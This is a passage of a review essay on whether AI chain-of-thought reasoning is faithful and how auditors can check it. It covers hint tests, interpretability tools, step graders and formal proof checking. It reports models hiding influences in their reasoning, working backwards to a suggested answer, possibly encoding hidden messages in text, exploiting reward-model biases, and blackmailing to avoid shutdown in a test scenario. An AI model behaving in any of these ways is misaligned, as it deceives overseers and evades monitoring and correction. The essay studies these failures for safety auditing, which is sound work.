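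All 15 open-weight models recorded this decision less often when the clue came through a tool than through a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Inability to read the clues doesn't explain these lower rates, since the 11 models given a separate reading test all identified the favoured side more than 80% of the time.

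For a safety reviewer, how often a hint slips through matters more than the disclosure rate by itself. Gema and colleagues calculate it as

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose chain records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the clue and this is disclosed in 80% of their reasoning chains, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. If it is disclosed in only 30%, unrecorded adoption is 35%. A model with a low disclosure rate can still have low unrecorded adoption if it seldom follows the clue.

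Chance is a bigger problem in this design than in a four-option quiz. The scenarios have two sides, with clues planted for each, so a model that always picked a side but was unaffected by the clue would match it about half the time. The observed match rate, pooled over the models, was between 43% and 58% in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not picked a side without the clue, but some of the undisclosed "adoptions" may still be coincidences. If tool outputs also influence models less, coincidences would make up a larger share of the tool cases and lower the disclosure rate there, though this seems unlikely to account for a gap of 77 points.

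Instructions helped only a little. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or operator) that told the model to credit its sources narrowed the gap in disclosure between clues in the user's message and clues from a tool for seven of the 15 models. For some of these, the gap narrowed partly because the models disclosed clues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by 7 points at most. The researchers also used other models as monitors to detect whether an answer had adopted the preference. Access to the chain of thought detectably helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the clue was in the user's message.

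### Whether silence proves unfaithfulness

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava make the main objection to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A network runs many computations in parallel, so any readable account of them has to leave things out. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model look harder for arguments in favour of B, and the arguments it finds and writes down lead it to answer B. The chain leaves out what started the search but contains the arguments that led to the answer. On this view, the test measures whether a chain is complete, not whether it is faithful.

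They first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought influenced by the hint did not mention it. They then ran other tests on the chains that omitted it.

One test replaced the whole chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. A chain passed if the answer changed, since this showed that the chain had affected it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that did not mention the hint passed, with a peak of 60% for the small models and 72% for two larger ones. Another test altered the model's weights so that it unlearned a single step, and then asked for an answer without any chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the test could score contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. This standard is lenient because one such step is enough for the whole chain to pass.

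A third test asked whether silent models mention the hint if they get more attempts. The researchers drew 128 samples per question and kept the n samples whose answers had moved to the hinted option. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that many of the omissions come from compression.

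This is weaker support than it looks, because the score can only rise or stay level as k grows, whatever the reason for the mentions. If every chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains did so would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, yet a doctor reading one chain would still see no mention 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that scores hardly rose for hints in metadata or visual marks, so whether a model can report a hint at all seems to depend on the type of hint. But those scores may just mean that the models almost never mention such hints, which should not reassure an auditor.

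Their best evidence comes from pairing each prompt, with and without the hint, with the chain written for the other. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. The direct effect is the change in p when the researcher adds the hint but keeps the chain written without it. The indirect effect is the change in p when the researcher leaves the hint out but pastes in the chain the model wrote with the hint present. In an invented example, p starts at 0.10. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Pasting in only the new chain raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. With the professor hint, every indirect effect in the three small models was distinguishable from zero, even though none of the chains named the professor.

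So the silent chains did affect the answers, but they may not have described the reasoning accurately. A rationalization can also have an indirect effect, because a chain almost always states its conclusion in the last steps, as Lanham and colleagues noticed. Text ending in "so the answer is B" will push a model towards B even if B was already its answer and the earlier steps were produced to fit it.

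The program that looked for mentions of the hint agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava reran two of their tests on chains with no hint words, and the findings held.

The objection does limit what a low score means. A low score shows that a model failed to disclose a known influence, but not whether the steps it did write were false. For the doctor with the misleading referral letter, the failure to disclose is bad enough. An engineer looking for the faulty step in a derivation may care much more about whether the written steps produced the answer.

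### Altering the steps and rewording them

A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps by editing them. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they had a model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the assistant continue from there.

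In one of their questions, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of the population owns four or more. The right answer is 7.2%. When the planted sentence had 20% instead of 24%, the assistant then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It clearly relied on the written steps in this case.

On other tasks, the assistant barely used its written steps. Compared with answering immediately, writing out the steps changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. A capable model seems to rely least on its written steps when a question is easy for it, so the steps are least informative on the questions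 it handles best. The assistant predates reasoning models, and the exact figures won't carry over to them.

In the dosing example, the model writes "10 mg/kg × 18 kg = 180 mg" but has copied last month's dose. A researcher can test for this by changing the written weight to 20 kg and letting the model continue. The multiplication should now give 200 mg, so if the model still answers 180 mg, it probably didn't use the multiplication to reach its answer.

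Editing the chain can't reveal an influence that the chain leaves out. The arguments for B may determine the answer, and so pass the test, even if the chain never mentions the professor who prompted them. The test can also raise false alarms. When several routes lead to the same answer, as with the redundant signs of a heart attack, removing one may not change the answer. Barez and colleagues also point out that an edited chain may be text the model would never have written, in which case a changed answer may only mean that the strange text confused the model.

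Rewording the chain of thought tests for a different failure. A model could in principle hide useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would not notice it. Lanham and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the chain without seeing the question, so it could not slip in the right answer. If the first model had relied on a code in the phrasing, its accuracy should have dropped, but it hardly changed. They also replaced the chain with rows of dots to test whether extra computing time alone would improve accuracy, and it did not.

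A paraphrase test would miss the copied dose, because "ten milligrams for each of the child's 18 kilograms" repeats the original's false explanation in different words. It would also miss a code based on which facts the model mentions, or in what order, if the paraphraser keeps them. The good result from 2023 isn't conclusive for current models. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary.

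Each test detects a different failure, so a model can improve on one without improving on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this by training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to do better on one test at a time. Training on one of the tests that edit the chain of thought improved the score on another such test in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the other kinds of test more often, in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25. They left out the hint test because its result depends heavily on who decides what counts as a mention of the hint. A developer who reports one improved score has therefore shown little, which is a reason for audit proposals to include several tests.

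Accuracy can't replace any of these scores. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) estimate how much each step depends on everything written before it, and how much of that dependence is on earlier sentences that the argument doesn't need. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the second amount divided by the first. It had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right, though unfaithful answers tended to be less certain. The measure takes the question as given, so it would not detect a hint planted there. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence from activations that concepts which affect a model's answer don't always appear in its chain of thought, which is consistent with the hint results.

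### Explanation or useful prediction

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought does not by itself explain what a model did. They require the answer to depend on the written steps and the text to include every critical cause. They also require sound logic, which is odd because they accept that a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. In one of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, when adding up the sides. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would not produce it.

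Barez and colleagues don't demand that the text record every operation in the network, so their dispute with Zaman and Srivastava is narrower than the two titles suggest. Both sides allow a chain of thought to leave things out, but they disagree about one that leaves out something decisive, such as a hint that changed the model's answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous where people's safety is at stake.

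They also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers by their claims to examine how researchers use chains of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the computation. This was the case in 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems. The samples are small, but reliance on the chain seems to be at least as common where mistakes could hurt someone.

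Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic, largely because they ask a different question, which is whether a model's explanations of itself help someone predict its behaviour. They find that the explanations do help. This is close to what an examiner needs, since the reason for reading the steps was that they might reveal failures that ordinary tests miss.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Someone who read "10 mg/kg" in the dosing model's chain would correctly predict its answer for every child whose weight had stayed the same. For the child who has grown to 20 kg, they would predict 200 mg, but the model would propose 180 mg. If 95 children in 100 had not changed weight, the reader would predict 95% of the answers correctly, but every error would involve a child who gets the wrong dose. An average gain in prediction is therefore not enough for a safety case. The examiner would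 have to find the cases where the model fails and measure prediction accuracy on them separately.

Barez and colleagues would keep using the chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but would ask anyone who presents it as an explanation to also report tests of its faithfulness. This position is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' result.

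## Looking inside the model: comparing the written steps with the computation

Hint tests detect only the influences that a researcher has thought to plant. To find others, an examiner would have to work out what the network computed and compare that with what the model wrote. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

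### Adding 36 and 59

When a user asks Haiku for only the answer to 36 + 59, it replies 95 without writing any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths inside the network. One estimates the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised entry in an addition table to find that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

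The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This explanation is sound but unfaithful, because when the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same rough-size and last-digit paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that did not have to match those explanations.

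The two methods can fail differently. A model that did not carry would answer 85, while one with a poor estimate of the size could answer 105 as easily as 85.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the example is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it seems. If Haiku had written out the carrying first, the school method might have produced the answer.

### How the researchers traced the paths

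Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, gets around this with a replacement model, a more readable approximation of part of the network. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. The replacement model swaps the perceptrons' neurons for a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one for Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

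For a given prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the replacement fails to match the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size indicates how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

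contribution = activation of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target

In an invented example, if the feature for "6 plus 9" has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to the feature for "the sum ends in 5", it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to that second feature. The resulting network of features and contributions is called an attribution graph. The researchers remove the parts that matter little to the output and group related features by hand.

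The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change the corresponding activations in Haiku and then continue running the model. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature was also active when Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year was 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku used the feature, since the last digit changed from that of 6 plus 9 to that of 9 plus 9.

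Some interventions give much weaker evidence that the graph is correct. The technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so features before that layer will behave as the graph predicts whether or not the graph is correct. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

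### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The study also found a case in which Haiku wrote a misleading chain of thought before its answer. The problem required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out an answer of 4 by hand. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The attribution graph for the 0.8 led back to the user's suggested answer of 4 and to the multiplication by 5 that was still to come. Haiku had in effect divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as a cosine. Suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or the division moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Haiku wrote steps that led to those instead. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

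A hint test would also have revealed the user's influence here, but the graph shows how the 4 produced a false intermediate step. It doesn't show why Haiku attended to the 4, because the method copies the attention patterns without tracing their causes. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor often won't have one.

A calculator would have been enough to show that the written step is false, since the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755. Looking inside the model would have been more useful if Haiku had worked backwards to a plausible step, such as a reading of symptoms that fit the diagnosis in a referral letter.

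### Probes, patching and translation into text

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes understanding a snapshot of a model's state from reconstructing how the model got from such states to its output. Auditors have several tools for understanding snapshots but fewer for reconstructing that process.

A linear probe is a small classifier that an examiner trains on activations with known labels. It calculates

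score = w · h + b

where h is the vector of activations at one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the score predicts the label on new cases better than a suitable baseline does, the activations contain information related to that label. The probe doesn't show that the model used it.

Suppose an examiner trains a probe to read the child's weight from the dosing model, and it correctly reads 18 kg. The model may encode the weight only because the record contains it, and still copy last month's dose. The probe may also be detecting last month's dose instead of the weight. If no child in the training set has changed weight, that dose is always ten times the weight, so a probe that learned to detect the dose would score just as well.

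Activation patching tests for causal use. The examiner runs the model on two inputs, saves an activation from one run, pastes it into the same place in the other run, and lets the model finish. Suppose two records differ only in last month's dose, 180 mg in one and 200 mg in the other. The model answers "200" with probability 0.05 on the first record and 0.95 on the second. Pasting in the activation for the old dose from the second record raises the first figure to 0.86. The share of the difference that this restores is

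(0.86 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90

A result this large shows that the pasted activation carried something that affected the answer on this prompt. To learn what it carried, the examiner needs pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. A result near zero is harder to interpret because the model may have the same information elsewhere, as with the redundant signs of a heart attack.

To test a detail in the patient's record, the examiner could edit the record instead of patching activations. Interventions on activations are more useful for intermediate conclusions that never appear in the text. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and Haiku suggests asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned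 it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. This is much better evidence that the features influenced the answer than a probe for preeclampsia would be.

Other methods translate activations into sentences. A researcher can paste an activation into a prompt and have the model describe it, or train a second model to answer questions about activations. A third approach trains one component to describe an activation and another to rebuild it from the description. These methods can express relationships that a probe cannot, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) warns that their descriptions may include statements with no basis in the activations. Rebuilding the activation is only a partial check, because a description with three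 true statements and one false one might still allow a good reconstruction.

A better check is to plant a known concept and see whether the description names it. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model's reports about itself. They inserted the representation of a concept, such as lightning, while Claude read a message saying that someone might have implanted a thought. They also began Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected one. In one set of trials, Claude named the right concept 54% of the time. With nothing inserted, its most likely answer was "elephant". That concept also appeared in the activations while Claude read the message, but nobody had implanted it. A fluent description of an activation therefore gives an examiner a hypothesis to test by intervention.

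### Readable concepts that do nothing

The same paper, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has the clearest demonstration that a model can represent a concept without using it. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of (change in final-layer activations / small change in this layer's activations)

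over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's own output matrix then converts this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts without changing the rest of the activation. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

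They then gave Sonnet passages in a language such as Spanish and set four kinds of task. The lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates in all four, but swapping it for "French" had very different effects:

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | The answer changes to French |
| Use the language to answer a question, such as naming an author who wrote in it | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
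| Continue the passage | Sonnet still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Sonnet still detects the switch |

The swap shows that the "Spanish" representation in Sonnet's activations was not making it write Spanish as it continued the passage. An examiner who found that representation could easily conclude that it was. The experiment used only eight passages, but the contrast was nearly complete. The result supports Li and colleagues' requirement that a faithful step also contribute causally to the answer.

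Probes have the same weakness, since most of what a probe picks up can have little effect on the answer. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unstated intermediate result and split its direction in two. The part that matched the lens's word directions accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the lens directions.

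Finding nothing with the lens doesn't rule out a problem either. Sonnet can continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines at about the right column, so it must be tracking their length. The lens showed no numbers while Sonnet did this, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked Sonnet for the length. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that routine computations can bypass the representations that the lens detects, and that bad behaviour that has become routine might do the same.

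When the researchers suppressed the strongest lens concepts throughout a task, Sonnet's performance on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. This fits the account of chain of thought as computation.

Researchers also used the lens to study whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a scenario where Sonnet could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and its reasoning identified the scenario as a test in 71% of them. The researchers then removed 28 directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "testing". Sonnet explicitly recognised the test in only 3% of runs after this change, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. By the 3/n rule, the original 180 runs alone would have put the rate below about 1.7%. These counts alone can't rule out that removing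 the directions disrupted Sonnet's judgement in other ways, though it still refused in most runs.

### Scoring a mismatch between circuit and text

All this work relies on researchers examining individual cases. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Their program picks a few informative tokens in each sentence of a chain of thought and traces the features that contributed to them. It then builds two graphs of the chain, each with one node per sentence, using the traced circuits for one and the model's average activations on each sentence for the other. If the distance between the graphs exceeds a threshold, the program labels the chain unfaithful.

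The program agreed with human labels on 69% to 78% of chains, depending on the dataset, an improvement on the 53% to 74% achieved by a language model that judged the text alone. But the name "internal-external discrepancy" overstates what the method compares, because both graphs come from the model's internal activations. Training makes the graphs differ more for chains that people have labelled unfaithful. The labellers relied on visible signs, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. They could not have known that a clean "10 mg/kg × 18 kg" concealed a copied dose, so the program's score doesn't show whether it would detect one.

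The detector's accuracy would also be a problem in use. If a detector is right 75% of the time for both faithful and unfaithful chains, and 100 chains in 1,000 are unfaithful, it flags 75 of the unfaithful chains and 225 of the faithful ones. Three out of four flags are then wrong, and it misses 25 unfaithful chains. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies a related approach to answers based on retrieved documents, and reports that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected attribution graphs than unfaithful ones.

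### Obstacles to using this as certification evidence

A certifier needs evidence about the cases a system will meet in use, including those whose graphs nobody can read. If an examiner drew 3,000 cases at random and understood a quarter of them, 2,250 would remain unexplained. The examiner would have no reason to assume that the system handled these in the same way as the rest, and they might well be the harder cases. Lindsey and colleagues' preeclampsia case had textbook symptoms. In a less clear-cut case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had weighed heart failure against a blocked coronary artery.

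Researchers also have no known correct account of what a network computed to check a graph against. An intervention can confirm one predicted effect while the graph misses another path. Training a model to have a known flaw partly solves this problem. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the scoring models used in its training. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. This is encouraging, but a planted flaw may leave a clearer trace than one that arises by accident.

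Each attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, and a chain of thought can contain tens of thousands of tokens. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of Shen and colleagues' four datasets, on a processor with 80 GB. Their own method roughly halved the peak memory by tracing fewer tokens. The graphs also take people a long time to read. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traced circuits in a diffusion model, reports that graphs still had a median of 310 or 493 nodes after pruning, depending on the type of target. At ten seconds a node, a graph of that size would take about 50 or 80 minutes to read. The Jacobian lens needs far less computation, with one matrix multiplication per layer, but it produces a list of words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct inference or a confused one.

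All these methods require reading the model's activations, and the causal tests also require changing them. None of the four vendors in Ansari's comparison gives its customers access to activations. Outsiders can do this work on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small Jacobian lens example on one. An examiner certifying a hospital product built on Claude would have to rely on Anthropic's own measurements or negotiate access to the model. The examiner would also need new measurements after a model update, because researchers fit each replacement model and lens to one set of weights.

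## Checking the argument itself: readers, step graders and formal proof

An examiner can check whether a model's written argument is sound using only the text, without access to the model's activations. The checker can be another language model, which is cheap to run but makes mistakes, or a program that checks formal logic, which makes very few mistakes but works only on formulas.

### Grading with and without the answer

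In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models find errors in written reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, in numbered steps. Physicists marked most of the resulting 237 traces, and a pair of debating language models marked all of them. They recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false statement. The lead author settled disagreements. Of the traces, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error on the way.

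Eight language models then graded the traces under several conditions. In the blind condition, the grader received the question and the whole trace. In the certified condition, it also received the reference answer and was told that this answer was correct, but that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In the stepwise condition, it received one new step at a time, without the reference answer, and any objection flagged the trace.

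Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed traces that a grader flags and the share of clean traces that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the grader saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed traces in which it found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, no answer | 0.637 | 26% |
| Whole trace and certified answer | 0.796 | 38% |
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 20% |

The certified answer seems to make the graders much better, but mostly it lets them compare conclusions. A rule that flagged a trace whenever its final answer differed from the reference would catch 83 of the 107 flawed traces and pass every clean one:

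(83/107 + 1) / 2 = 0.888

This beats the average grader without reading any steps, but it misses all 24 traces that reached the right answer through an error. The graders showed the same pattern when given the certified answer. They caught 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer traces, but their catch rate on the other 24 fell by 8 points, which could be chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the traces fixed and gave graders false reference answers. When a trace's wrong conclusion was certified as correct, the rate at which graders flagged the trace was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a grader had found the exact error without a reference answer, but in 98 of these the same grader passed the trace when given the false one. Certifying a wrong answer for a sound trace raised the flag rate by 58 points. In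 83% of the new flags, the grader identified an error in a step in the middle of the argument, in effect inventing one. Wrong reference answers also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 benchmark answers they reviewed closely to be incorrect or physically defective.

Anyone who reads a trace before the outcome is known is in the same position as the blind or stepwise graders. A doctor reviewing a recommendation has no answer key, and a monitor that must stop a system before it acts may not even have a conclusion to check. Accuracy figures from graders who knew the answer will therefore overstate how well either would do. A doctor who already believes a mistaken referral letter might resemble a grader with a false certificate, although the study tested only language models.

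Individual graders differed widely from these averages. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0.844 when blind, catching 73% of flawed traces and wrongly flagging 4% of clean ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything and scored 0.525. But even a good grader could still be misled by a false certificate, which cut Fable 5's flag rate on wrong-answer traces from 83% to 19%.

The figures for finding the exact step probably understate the graders' ability. When the physicists and the debating models both named a first error, they chose the same step only 51% of the time. On the 19 traces where all the labels agreed, blind graders found the step 38% of the time. The stepwise condition also penalises long traces, because false alarms add up. A grader that wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps will flag 31% of sound 12-step traces. Yeadon and colleagues therefore don't treat the gap between 0.614 and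 0.637 as a measure of how much hiding the conclusion reduces performance.

Most of the errors in traces with right answers were also minor. In 22 of the 24 traces, the model repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't affect the result. In the other two, the model reached the right answer without a valid argument for it.

### Orderly arguments for wrong conclusions

A grader can check whether the steps support the conclusion without checking whether the conclusion is true. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) had GPT-4o audit several older models this way. The method works when a model contradicts itself. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The auditor pointed out the contradiction and the model changed its answer to 45. Across 500 school maths problems with wrong suggestions, the audit raised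 Llama's accuracy from 90.2% to 96.6%. In the example above, the auditor also told the model not to prioritise outside hints, which may explain some of the recovery.

The method fails when the steps and the conclusion are wrong together. On 51 of 1,000 questions about cause and effect, none of the five models recovered from its initial error, even after the auditor named the type of mistake. Chang and Geng describe the traces as well formed, with clear variables and coherent arguments, but filled with the same biased conclusions. In 16 cases, the reasoning used correlations such as historical trends to support a claim about what an intervention would do. A hospital's records might show, for example, that patients on a certain drug have fewer strokes. That doesn't mean the drug prevents strokes, since doctors may prescribe it to healthier patients. (Eight of the 51 traces contained a verdict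 and no reasoning at all, so the number of orderly but biased arguments is smaller than 51.)

Here too, the measured effect of criticism depends on which model judges the answers. When GPT-4o judged the results, criticism seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled. When GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, Claude spoiled 11 more than it corrected.

### From a sentence to a verdict

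Formal logic can replace fallible graders for one part of the task, checking whether a step follows from its premises. A program, usually a language model, first translates the step into a formula. A solver, commonly Z3, then looks for values that make the premises and the negation of the conclusion true together. It can often prove that no such values exist, which means the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

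Take the dosing rule again, for the child who now weighs 20 kg:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. | for every x, dose(x) = 10 × weight(x) |
| The child weighs 20 kg. | weight(child) = 20 |
| So the child should get 180 mg. | dose(child) = 180 |

The first two formulas force the dose to be 200, so no values satisfy all three, and the solver rejects the step as a contradiction. If the model writes 200 mg instead, the solver combines the two premises with "dose(child) ≠ 200", finds no solution, and accepts the step. If the record gives no weight, 180 mg is possible but doesn't follow. The solver can then give a counterexample, such as a weight of 25 kg and a dose of 250 mg.

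A proof assistant such as Lean suits arguments that are too hard for a solver to settle by searching. A person or a model writes the whole proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference.

### How much reasoning passes

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applied Z3 to ordinary chains of thought written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model translates each step, and Z3 checks it against what the chain has already established. If the step doesn't follow, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source document or in common sense, such as the fact that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A chain passes only if every step follows from premises that don't contradict one another.

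The last column here is calculated from the published figures:

| Task | Chains that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a right answer, which is true for the logic puzzles. On the biomedical questions, chains that passed were right only about four percentage points more often than the rest, and nearly one in six passing chains had a wrong answer. Z3 is unlikely to have made a logical error in those cases, so the fault was more likely in a translation or a premise.

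When a chain failed, the researchers showed the model the solver's objections and asked for a revision. This raised the biomedical pass rate to 33.4%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.4% to 82.0%. The revisions seem to have made the arguments easier to verify without making many more answers right. These pass rates may understate what is now possible, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and a newer model would probably translate better.

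Later systems check a model's reasoning during generation or training. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step as the model generates it and logs the verdicts for auditors. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver during training to reward steps that add something new and penalise contradictions.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has the model write a list of small inferences. Each entry gives a conclusion in Lean's notation, the premises it depends on and the rule that justifies it. The paper claims that this format enforces faithful reasoning. That claim is too strong, because the prompt tells the model to think in a separate section before writing the list. Checking the list can show that the argument is valid, but the model may have reached its answer some other way.

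### Lean and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formal checking has gone furthest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI included Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that results without a Lean version could contain problems.

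Most of the results had no Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) had machine-checkable code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later gave a figure of about 42% of the main results. The figures may differ because OpenAI had added more formal proofs, as it had promised, or because the results were counted differently.

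The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae, he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are the majority.

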